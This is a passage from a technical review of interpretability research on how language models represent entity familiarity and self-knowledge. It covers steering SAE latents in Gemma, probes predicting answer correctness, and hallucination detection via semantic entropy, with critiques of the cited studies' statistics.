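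Che and Li then measured how far this steering goes beyond the latent's natural range. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, the latent's unedited value before the threshold had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. Steering raises it to about 118. They ran the same questions with the latent set either to 15.5, around the 95th percentile of its ordinary values, or to the value that steering reaches. They made these edits only at the entity token.

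| Latent's value | Abstentions out of 400 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 148 | |
| 15.5 | 154 | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8 | 196 | +12.0 |

This could reflect a mechanism that only extreme values trigger, a possibility Che and Li raise, but a weak linear effect would give much the same result. Twelve points over a rise of about 113 units is roughly 0.1 points per unit. At that rate, going from 4.8 to 15.5 should add about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 that Che and Li observed. Either way, the latent does very little at ordinary values. In the paired questions they used for installation and removal, its average activation was only 4.6 units higher for unknown names than for known ones, which would add about half a point at this rate.

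The edit at the entity token also had a much smaller effect than the original steering, 12 points against 46, even though it set the latent to the same value there. The original steering also acted on the tokens after the name, and most of its effect seems to come from those later tokens, although Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent for its behaviour at the name itself. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions from the same pool.

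The installation and removal tests used 148 pairs. Gemma abstained on 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity ones, a difference of 41 questions (27.7 percentage points).

| Latent | Test | Net change in abstentions | Fraction of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Installation | +5 | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) |
| Unknown | Removal | −3 | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known | Installation | +2 | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) |
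| Known | Removal | −8 | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

For the known latent, installation gives a known name the low value of an unknown one, and removal gives an unknown name the high value of a known one. All four intervals include zero, and they are wide because there are only 148 pairs. The data make it very unlikely that either latent carries most of the difference, but the unknown latent could still carry a third of it. Curiously, the largest of the four estimates is for the known latent, which hardly lowered abstention under steering.

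Che and Li also tested whether the known latent affects accuracy, using 500 of their pairs of common names and rare aliases, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name (7.6 to 14.8). Copying the whole residual stream state from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, at the same layer and token, recovered nearly all of this gain, 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). The state at the name therefore contains the information that raises accuracy, but this latent's value does not account for the gain.

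To check whether any edit within the natural range could change what the model does, Che and Li ran a positive control. They fitted a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. Setting the projection to its average on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 held-out prompts. This test is easier than the ones with names because the edit acts on the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing, whereas an edit at the name can affect the answer only through the attention of later tokens.

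Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar gap between the effects of large and natural-sized edits in tasks that don't involve names. In one, they gave Llama English words matched with the wrong Spanish translations, then tried to restore correct translation with a steering vector. In another, Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the natural difference between the correct and scrambled prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. They produced 82% and 54% of the effect of copying the correct prompt's states at the chosen layer and every later one. Shrunk to the natural length, they produced 1.7% and 0.7% of that effect.

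However, copying in the state from the correct prompt at only the chosen layer also did almost nothing. That state comes from a run in which the model does the task correctly, so a weak result at one layer doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information.

Shih and colleagues also found that a modest edit can work. They trained a model to solve a puzzle by writing down the current state after each move, then changed its internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The edit was about as large as the average difference between the two states. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the next move changed, the answer changed accordingly. This is much better evidence that the model uses the representation than a rise in abstention would be, because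 the edit affects later steps as the representation's supposed meaning predicts.

### Why one latent can fail when the model uses the concept

The model may use familiarity without relying on any one latent, so Che and Li fitted and tested a direction in Gemma like the Llama one above. They call both directions dense because neither is limited to a single latent. For comparison, they tested a set of 147 SAE features that Samuel Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The behaviour in this test is the model's preference for "is" over "are".

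| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

The Gemma direction and the unknown latent act at the same layer and token, and both were tested on the same pairs of questions. Removing the direction eliminated 25 of the 41 extra abstentions, compared with 3 for the latent. So Gemma seems to use something about the name when it abstains, and the latent captures little of it. It is less clear what Gemma uses. The direction is a difference of averages, so it includes everything that distinguishes the two groups of names, such as how unusual their spelling is.

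Removing the direction has a large effect in Gemma and installing it has a small one, while Llama shows the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how two simple circuits can produce these patterns. If a behaviour needs two signals together, removing either one stops it, but installing one alone does nothing. If either signal is enough, installing one produces the behaviour, but removing one has no effect because the other remains. Gemma's direction looks more like one of several signals the model needs together, and Llama's more like one of several that would each be enough. The effect of removal may also understate the direction's role because later components compensate for the edit, as Che and Li suggest for Llama.

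A single latent can fail both tests and still contribute to abstention if the model abstains only when enough latents are active. Suppose that ten latents each weakly indicate that a name is unfamiliar, and the model abstains when at least five are active. An unknown name activates eight of them and a known name activates two. Installing one more on the known name makes three, so the model still answers, and removing one from the unknown name leaves seven, so it still abstains. Both fractions are therefore zero for every latent, even though the ten together determine whether the model abstains. The agreement features fit this explanation in one respect, since Che and Li edited all 147 of them together, at six points in the model.

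The results for the agreement features also depend on how one writes a value into the model. Che and Li's first method added the features' own directions to the state. A second method matched the requested feature values far more exactly but changed the rest of the state differently, which matters because later layers take the state itself as input, not the SAE's description of it. With the second method, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56.

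The denominator of these fractions may also be too large. It is the full difference between two prompts, but even copying the whole state at the name might not transfer all of that difference, because later tokens also attend to the rest of the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing every partial edit with a copy of the whole state at the same place. Che and Li report such a copy for the alias test but not for abstention. If copying the whole state at the name transferred only half of the 41-question difference, the unknown latent's 5 questions would be about a quarter of what an edit there could achieve, instead of an eighth.

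Copying part of a model's state can have a larger effect than copying all of it, when the rest of the state pushes the output back. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, copying a single trained direction in a small Qwen model moved the output three times as far as copying the entire state. That direction came from training that rewarded large effects. Che and Li's dense directions are differences of averages, so they were not selected for their effect, but without a whole-state copy for comparison, it is hard to be sure how to interpret Llama's 0.89.

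Setting the activation along a direction to a value that occurs naturally can also change the output through a route the network never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The first copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output. The third copies the input and produces the output. The value along the direction halfway between the first two units varies with the input, because the first unit does. But copying that value from another input changes both units, so the second becomes active and changes the output. Che and Li note that this problem is less likely in the residual stream, where they made their edits.

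### Detecting an invented name without being able to steer

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked whether the direction that best detects an invented entity also makes the model decline to answer. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A probe on the last token of the prompt separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards.

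That perfect score is weak evidence about harder cases, since most of these names sound made up. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to sort 83% of the questions correctly. Even so, the model plainly had the information, and Galeone and colleagues estimate that it still made up an answer about 70% of the time.

Their attempts to use this information mostly failed. The difference between the average states for invented and real entities separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often. An SAE latent at layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined. Ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguished the two groups also had no effect.

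They then measured the angle between the detection and refusal directions. They built the refusal direction from the output matrix, which converts the final state into a score for each token. They averaged the matrix's rows for words such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for words such as "The" and "Yes". The cosine between this direction and the detection difference of averages was −0.06. They also built a second detection direction from the output matrix, using cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so the two are only slightly related. In three other models the cosine was also between 0.12 and 0.20.

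The angle depends on word lists that the researchers chose by hand, and the lists overlap. "I" counts as both a cautious opening and a refusal, while "It" counts as cautious in one list and compliant in the other. The angle also does not predict what a model will do. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and declined every question about an invented entity. Galeone and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use the cosine to tell whether a behaviour is steerable.

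The paper's title also slightly overstates the failure. The second detection direction steered the model, cutting fabricated answers on 100 invented entities from about 70% to 40% without causing it to decline any of 50 real questions. This is unsurprising because that direction directly promotes words such as "Unfortunately".

Rotating the direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction seemed to improve the results. The model declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names, up from 40% without intervention, and 60% of questions with subtler inventions, such as a fictitious treaty, up from 13%. It wrongly declined one of 55 real questions. But this test didn't compare the rotated direction with the unrotated one. In an earlier test on 20 invented entities, the model declined 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one, so the rotation may have contributed very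 little.

Evidence from a larger, newer model also suggests that a feature can detect what a model knows without giving control over its behavior. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B and found one with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering with that latent had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Ablating 200 latents together raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero.

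Steering can also work along several different directions, so success with one does not show that the model normally uses it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, one each with a probe, an SAE latent and direct optimisation. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet steering along any of them turned most made-up answers into responses that began like refusals. Only about a third went on to be actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same opening word, without steering its internal state, also produced actual refusals about a third of the time. In this model, steering may have worked mainly by changing the first word.

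### The case for the original finding

Ferrando and colleagues have a good reply to these objections. Besides steering the model, they removed the unknown latent's direction from its weights, which reduced abstention without pushing the latent to an extreme value.

The weight edit also acts much more broadly than Che and Li's removal test, which acts at one layer and one token and leaves any copies of the information elsewhere intact. Setting the projection onto Che and Li's refusal direction to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points (1 to 10), while ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points (35 to 55). A removal test at the name alone could understate the unknown latent's role just as badly.

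But this edit tests the direction, which is not quite the same as the latent. An SAE latent reads the state along one vector and writes along another. According to Che and Li, moving the state by one unit along the unknown latent's writing direction raises the latent's score by only about 0.28, so removing that direction from the weights doesn't simply switch the latent off. Ferrando and colleagues also report no comparison with random latents for this edit, so it is unclear how much abstention would fall if some other direction were removed.

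Redundancy can explain only part of the evidence against the unknown latent. If the latent were one of several signals that are each enough to make the model abstain, removing it would have little effect, as Che and Li found. But installing it should then work well, and it transferred only 12% of the difference. Rescue might have revealed a hidden contribution, but Che and Li did not run it on either latent. The explanation that best fits both results is that the latent makes a small contribution alongside many others, which is much weaker than the "crucial role" that Ferrando and colleagues suggest for its direction. Removing the dense direction at the name alone eliminated 61% of the difference, which is better evidence that Gemma uses familiarity when it abstains than any result so far for the latent.

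## Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A model that abstains only on unfamiliar names will still give false answers about familiar ones. For example, it may recognise the footballer Robert Lewandowski and credit him with a world championship he never won. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and correctness on the same names in Bielik, a family of Polish language models, and found errors of this kind.

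The four models have about 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka compiled lists of athletes, cities, writers and musicians, each with 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt, in Polish, asks for one sentence saying who the person is or what the place is. All the main measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

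### Concentrated and spread-out activity

The idea behind the study is that recalling something should activate a few neurons strongly, while making something up should spread activity over many. To test this, Brzezinka took the activations aᵢ of the neurons in one MLP sublayer and converted them into shares of the total:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

Two measures of dispersion follow from the shares, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the spectral entropy S:

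IPR = Σ pᵢ²

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations 3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the first neuron has a share of 0.75 and the others about 0.083 each. The IPR is 0.58 and the entropy is 0.84. If all four activations are equal, each share is 0.25, the IPR falls to 0.25 and the entropy rises to 1.39. The effective number of active neurons is 1/IPR, which is 1.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. Doubling every activation changes neither measure. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and a few can have enormous values whatever the input, so Brzezinka capped the highest 1% first.

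The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and domain. A linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Computing the dispersion measures requires no labelled examples, but Brzezinka used labels to pick the best layer and the better measure, which inflates the scores. When the athletes' labels were shuffled and the same selection was repeated, 95% of the scores fell below about 0.71, so selection cannot account for the result. A score is high whichever group of names produces the more concentrated activity, so the scores alone do not confirm that it is the familiar names.

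Name length alone does not seem to explain the scores above. For athletes, the number of tokens separates famous from invented names with an AUROC of only 0.68 in the two smaller models and 0.61 in the two larger ones. The dispersion measures also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones, a comparison that involves no invented names, at 0.97 to 1.00. They separated obscure names from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, which would not be expected if they tracked only familiarity. The measures may also respond to how natural a name looks, or the models may have seen some of the obscure athletes a few times.

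The wording of the prompt also affected how well probes worked across domains. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model, but in the 7B model a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. The prompts about cities began with "What is" and all the others with "Who is". Brzezinka rewrote the prompts for cities and writers to begin with "What do you know about", and probes trained on writers then scored almost 1.00 on cities in all four models. Probes trained on cities still scored only about 0.82 on writers in the two larger models, which the wording does not explain.

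### How often the answers were right

Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete from each model. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the answers about famous athletes twice, once strictly and once leniently. The strict grader judged whether an answer was factually correct. The lenient grader required the right identity and sport and no invented major achievements, but allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

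| Model | Familiarity AUROC | All five right, strict | All five right, lenient | At least three right, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 19 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 36 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 34 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 41 of 42 |

The activations of the smallest model (1.5B) separate famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet it didn't answer fully correctly about any of the famous ones. The strict count requires all five answers about an athlete to pass, so a score of zero doesn't mean the model knew nothing. If each answer had an independent 70% chance of passing, all five would pass only 17% of the time. By the most lenient count, the model knew something about nearly half of the athletes.

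Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are distinct and follow different scaling curves. The distinction is well supported, but the difference in scaling is harder to assess because telling Lewandowski from an invented athlete is so easy that even the smallest model scores near the maximum. Brzezinka acknowledges that familiarity with less famous names could still improve a lot with model size.

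The Bielik models also made almost no use of familiarity in deciding whether to answer. Two thirds of the questions about athletes were about obscure or invented people, but the 2,520 sampled answers included only two refusals, both from the 11B model, and one hedge. The prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which probably discourages abstention but doesn't prevent it. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference in refusals probably comes from how the developers trained the models to respond.

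Results are inconsistent on whether the activations distinguish true from false answers about famous athletes. In the 11B model, a probe separated athletes with five passing answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.93, but the second group had only nine athletes. In the 1.5B model, the most even split was 19 athletes with at least three passing answers against 23 without. The probe scored 0.58 on this split, lower than the 0.68 it reached on shuffled labels. In the 11B model, the dispersion measures did about as well as the entropy of the first answer token, at 0.68 and 0.70. A weak signal would be easy to miss with only 42 athletes, so the study doesn't rule one out.

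### Popularity, some facts and this fact

Three quantities distinguish recognising a name from knowing a fact more precisely. The first, c(e, r), is the probability that a model answers correctly when asked for attribute r of entity e, such as a footballer's birthplace.

Popularity is how often the name appears in the training text. Researchers seldom have that text, so they often use Wikipedia page views as a substitute. Recall of some facts is the average over the R attributes that one might ask about:

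k(e) = (1/R) Σ c(e, r)

Recall of this fact is c(e, r) for the one attribute in the question.

Suppose a model always gets three facts about a footballer right and two others wrong, so k is 0.6. A score that depends only on the name is the same for all five questions, so its AUROC on them is 0.5, even if it estimates k perfectly.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained probes to estimate how much a model knows about an entity from its representation of the name alone. The estimates were good predictors of the model's average accuracy on questions about the entity, so they can help decide which subjects need outside sources. For single facts, *Inside-Out* (2025) proposes a stricter standard than one right answer, because a model may answer differently when the question is reworded. It measures knowledge by how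 well the model can score correct answers above plausible wrong ones across different phrasings of the question.

The follow-up, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), replaced the famous and obscure groups with 1,200 real Polish entities, spread evenly over ten levels of page views, and added 240 invented ones. Among the real entities, Bielik-11B's familiarity score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with page views. The correlation was about 0.1 for Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, which are not specialised in Polish. Further training on Polish text raised it from 0.19 to 0.36 in a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the idea that the signal reflects how much text about an entity the model was trained on, although page views are only a rough guide to that.

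Accuracy also rose with page views, from 6% for the least viewed tenth of entities to 68% for the most viewed tenth in Bielik-11B. Across this range, the familiarity probe predicted whether the model would get most answers about an entity wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. In both Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the probe predicted errors even after Brzezinka controlled for page views and domain. So familiarity is a fairly good guide to correctness when names range from obscure to famous. The earlier study found so little because it compared only famous athletes, whose familiarity varies much less.

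Errors about famous names can also be hard to detect for another reason. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is drawing on a real association, since Obama lived there for years. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared errors like this with errors that have little to do with the name, such as naming a random city for someone the model has never read about. (Their example of a correct completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, is itself false. He taught there.)

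To sort the errors, they blocked later tokens from attending to the name and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers in this model.

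| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Part of this gap comes from the sorting, because errors count as associated when they depend on the name at least as much as a typical correct answer does. But the sorting doesn't guarantee that a probe on the name or the last token will do badly, so the result still suggests that these probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the entity, and much less whether what it recalls answers the question.

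Associated errors are also more common for popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. In the most popular of three groups of subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. In the least popular group, only 1% were associated errors. A detector based on familiarity would therefore miss many errors about well-known subjects, though most errors even there were unassociated, and so easier to detect.

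### Predicting success from the question alone

A probe that reads the whole question could in principle do better, because by then the model has combined the name with the attribute. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) as P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. A question with 20 right answers went into the training set 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the entire model to predict the label from the question's last token.

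Since this changes the whole model, it shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, not necessarily what its activations contained beforehand. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. P(IK) also increased when the prompt included relevant information. For an obscure question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

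A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that a model knows the answer. Owain Evans pointed out to Kadavath and colleagues that a model asked for a composite number from 1 to 100 would be correct about three quarters of the time if it picked integers in that range at random.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) left the model unchanged. They recorded its internal state at the end of each question, then let it answer. They averaged the states for questions it answered correctly and for those it answered incorrectly, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A question's score is the projection of its state onto this direction, measured from the midpoint of the two averages.

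They fitted the direction on TriviaQA in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested it on other questions without refitting. For comparison, they trained a predictor for each model on the same labels of right and wrong answers, using a numerical summary of the question's text produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

| Test questions | Direction in the model | Text of the question only |
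|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor beat the internal direction in five of the six models, so one can apparently predict much of a model's success on trivia without looking inside it. The internal direction did much better on new kinds of factual question, which is the paper's best evidence that it captures more than the topics of the training questions.

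The trivia direction clearly failed only on GSM8K. It worked very well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness have different directions, but the more important difference may be that GSM8K problems take several steps.

Very high and very low scores seem to reflect the model's confidence. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had the lowest scores, even lower than those with other wrong answers. In one of the highest-scoring errors, Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. As with Lewandowski, the error is about a famous person.

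Probes can predict a model's success in maths if they are trained on maths. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, report an AUROC of 0.84 for a small maths model, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the words in the problem. But prediction got harder when a model reasoned for longer. As OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% and the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because success depends increasingly on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe reads its state. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the limits of linear probes may explain some of the drop. Current models often reason at length, so high scores on short trivia answers are a poor guide to how well probes would work on these models.

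### Is the model predicting itself?

A probe given only the question could succeed by recognising questions that are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different training text, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right.

| | Only A is right (650 questions) | Only B is right (826 questions) |
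|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) of B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher values to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 percentage points. P(IK) therefore depends partly on the model, but probably much more on the general difficulty of the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes later work with a similar result, in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes made for one model.

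A probe can also use a question's topic as a shortcut. If a model is bad at one subject, a probe that only recognises the subject will predict many of the model's failures, but it will also predict failure on an easy question in that subject whose answer the model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) makes this argument and adds that a probe can use the format of a question, such as multiple choice or short answer, in a similar way.

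A question-only probe cannot distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) shows this with programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether a program would be correct with an AUROC of 0.891 across different problems, but only 0.514 between programs written for the same problem, where chance is 0.5. A probe on the last token of the program reached 0.620 between programs for the same problem, so even after the code was complete, most of the probe's success came from recognising problems on which the model tends to fail.

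### Moving a probe to other datasets

Reading the answer helps more with short factual questions. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) probed the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For an instruction-trained Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the answer. On maths problems it rose from 0.72 to 0.92.

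They then trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. The datasets covered trivia, films, maths, sentiment in film reviews and several kinds of common-sense reasoning. Most of the probes' scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a general signal of truth because the model's output scores for the answer tokens usually predicted errors just as well. The probes did better than the output scores mainly when the training and test datasets needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truth and no universal one.

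The method reverses the score of a probe that ranks answers backwards, so an AUROC of 0.3 becomes 0.7. This makes transfer look better than it would be in practice. But two predictors with the same AUROC may catch different errors, so a probe that only matches the AUROC of the output scores could still add information.

A probe may also fail to transfer because its direction has picked up the topic or wording of its training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions fitted on their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, while the direction from the more varied TriviaQA transferred best. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on many varied datasets at once generalise to new tasks.

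*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar benefit from varied training data in larger models. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the score for Mistral-7B by 42 points on one dataset and 33 on another. In the older GPT-2 models, the gain was at most 5 points. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect with P(IK). Its AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752 when they added story completion, arithmetic and programming to the trivia questions in its training data.

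How well a probe transfers to other datasets also depends on the model. Kazei transferred correctness probes between three datasets in three small models and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. In Llama, the margin was 18.9 points on the training dataset and 15.2 on the others. In Gemma, the margin was larger than Llama's on the training dataset, but on the others the probes did worse on average than always guessing the more common label.

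## Being unsure and being wrong

Uncertainty is the spread of a model's probability over possible answers, and measuring it doesn't require knowing which answer is right. A probe can predict many of a model's errors just by detecting uncertainty. But a model can also split its probability between two answers and pick the right one, or give the same wrong answer every time.

The usual measure is entropy, with the same formula that Brzezinka applied to neurons. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

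H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For free text, semantic entropy is more useful because it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compute it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* by sampling several answers to each question, grouping answers that imply each other, and taking the entropy over the groups. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the samples.

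Suppose a model gives five answers about where an athlete was born. Three say Berlin in different words, one says Hamburg and one says Munich. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95 nats

If the five sampled answers were all different cities, the entropy would be 1.61. If all five are Berlin, the entropy is 0, whether the athlete was born in Berlin or Vienna.

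Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final hidden state. The method sometimes fails to group answers correctly by meaning. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others, and the method counted this as uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

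### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

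They then tested how well several methods could tell each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

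Semantic entropy's poor result follows almost entirely from how self-consistent errors are defined. If every such error has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can have a lower one, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The fall in the probes' scores is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it. But the probes stay well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about confident errors that repeated sampling misses.

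Taking more samples should reveal that some apparently certain errors are uncertain. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time produces five matching samples 59% of the time, but twenty matching samples only 12% of the time. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) reports such a test on systems that look up documents before answering. For 68% of one system's errors on a set of multi-step questions, all 20 samples agreed, which suggests that many of these errors are stable.

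A model may consistently give a wrong answer to one wording of a question but answer correctly when the question is reworded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) retested wrong answers using 30 paraphrases, along with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they concluded that the model could access the relevant knowledge. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, because for a typical question in this group, only 17% of the paraphrases worked in a Gemma model and 13% in a Llama model. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models can be wrong with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge.

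Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation if the model stays wrong on every version of the question and never expresses doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that changes from one sample to the next. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published detection methods and found that they flagged openly uncertain responses more often than confident errors. Signals from inside the model were more useful than its outputs for detecting the errors that persisted.

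### A latent for things that are unknown

Ferrando and colleagues, who found the recognition latents in Gemma, also looked for latents that predict wrong answers. They used chat models and discarded the questions on which a model abstained. They read the model's state at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, rather than at the name.

For the recognition latents they had compared how often each latent fired. Here they compared how strongly it fired, since a model might be slightly unsure even when it answers correctly. Their measure was the t-statistic, which apart from its sign is

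t = (μ(wrong) − μ(right)) / √(s²(wrong)/n(wrong) + s²(right)/n(right))

where μ is a latent's average activation, s its standard deviation and n the number of answers. As before, they chose the latent whose weakest score across the types of entity was highest.

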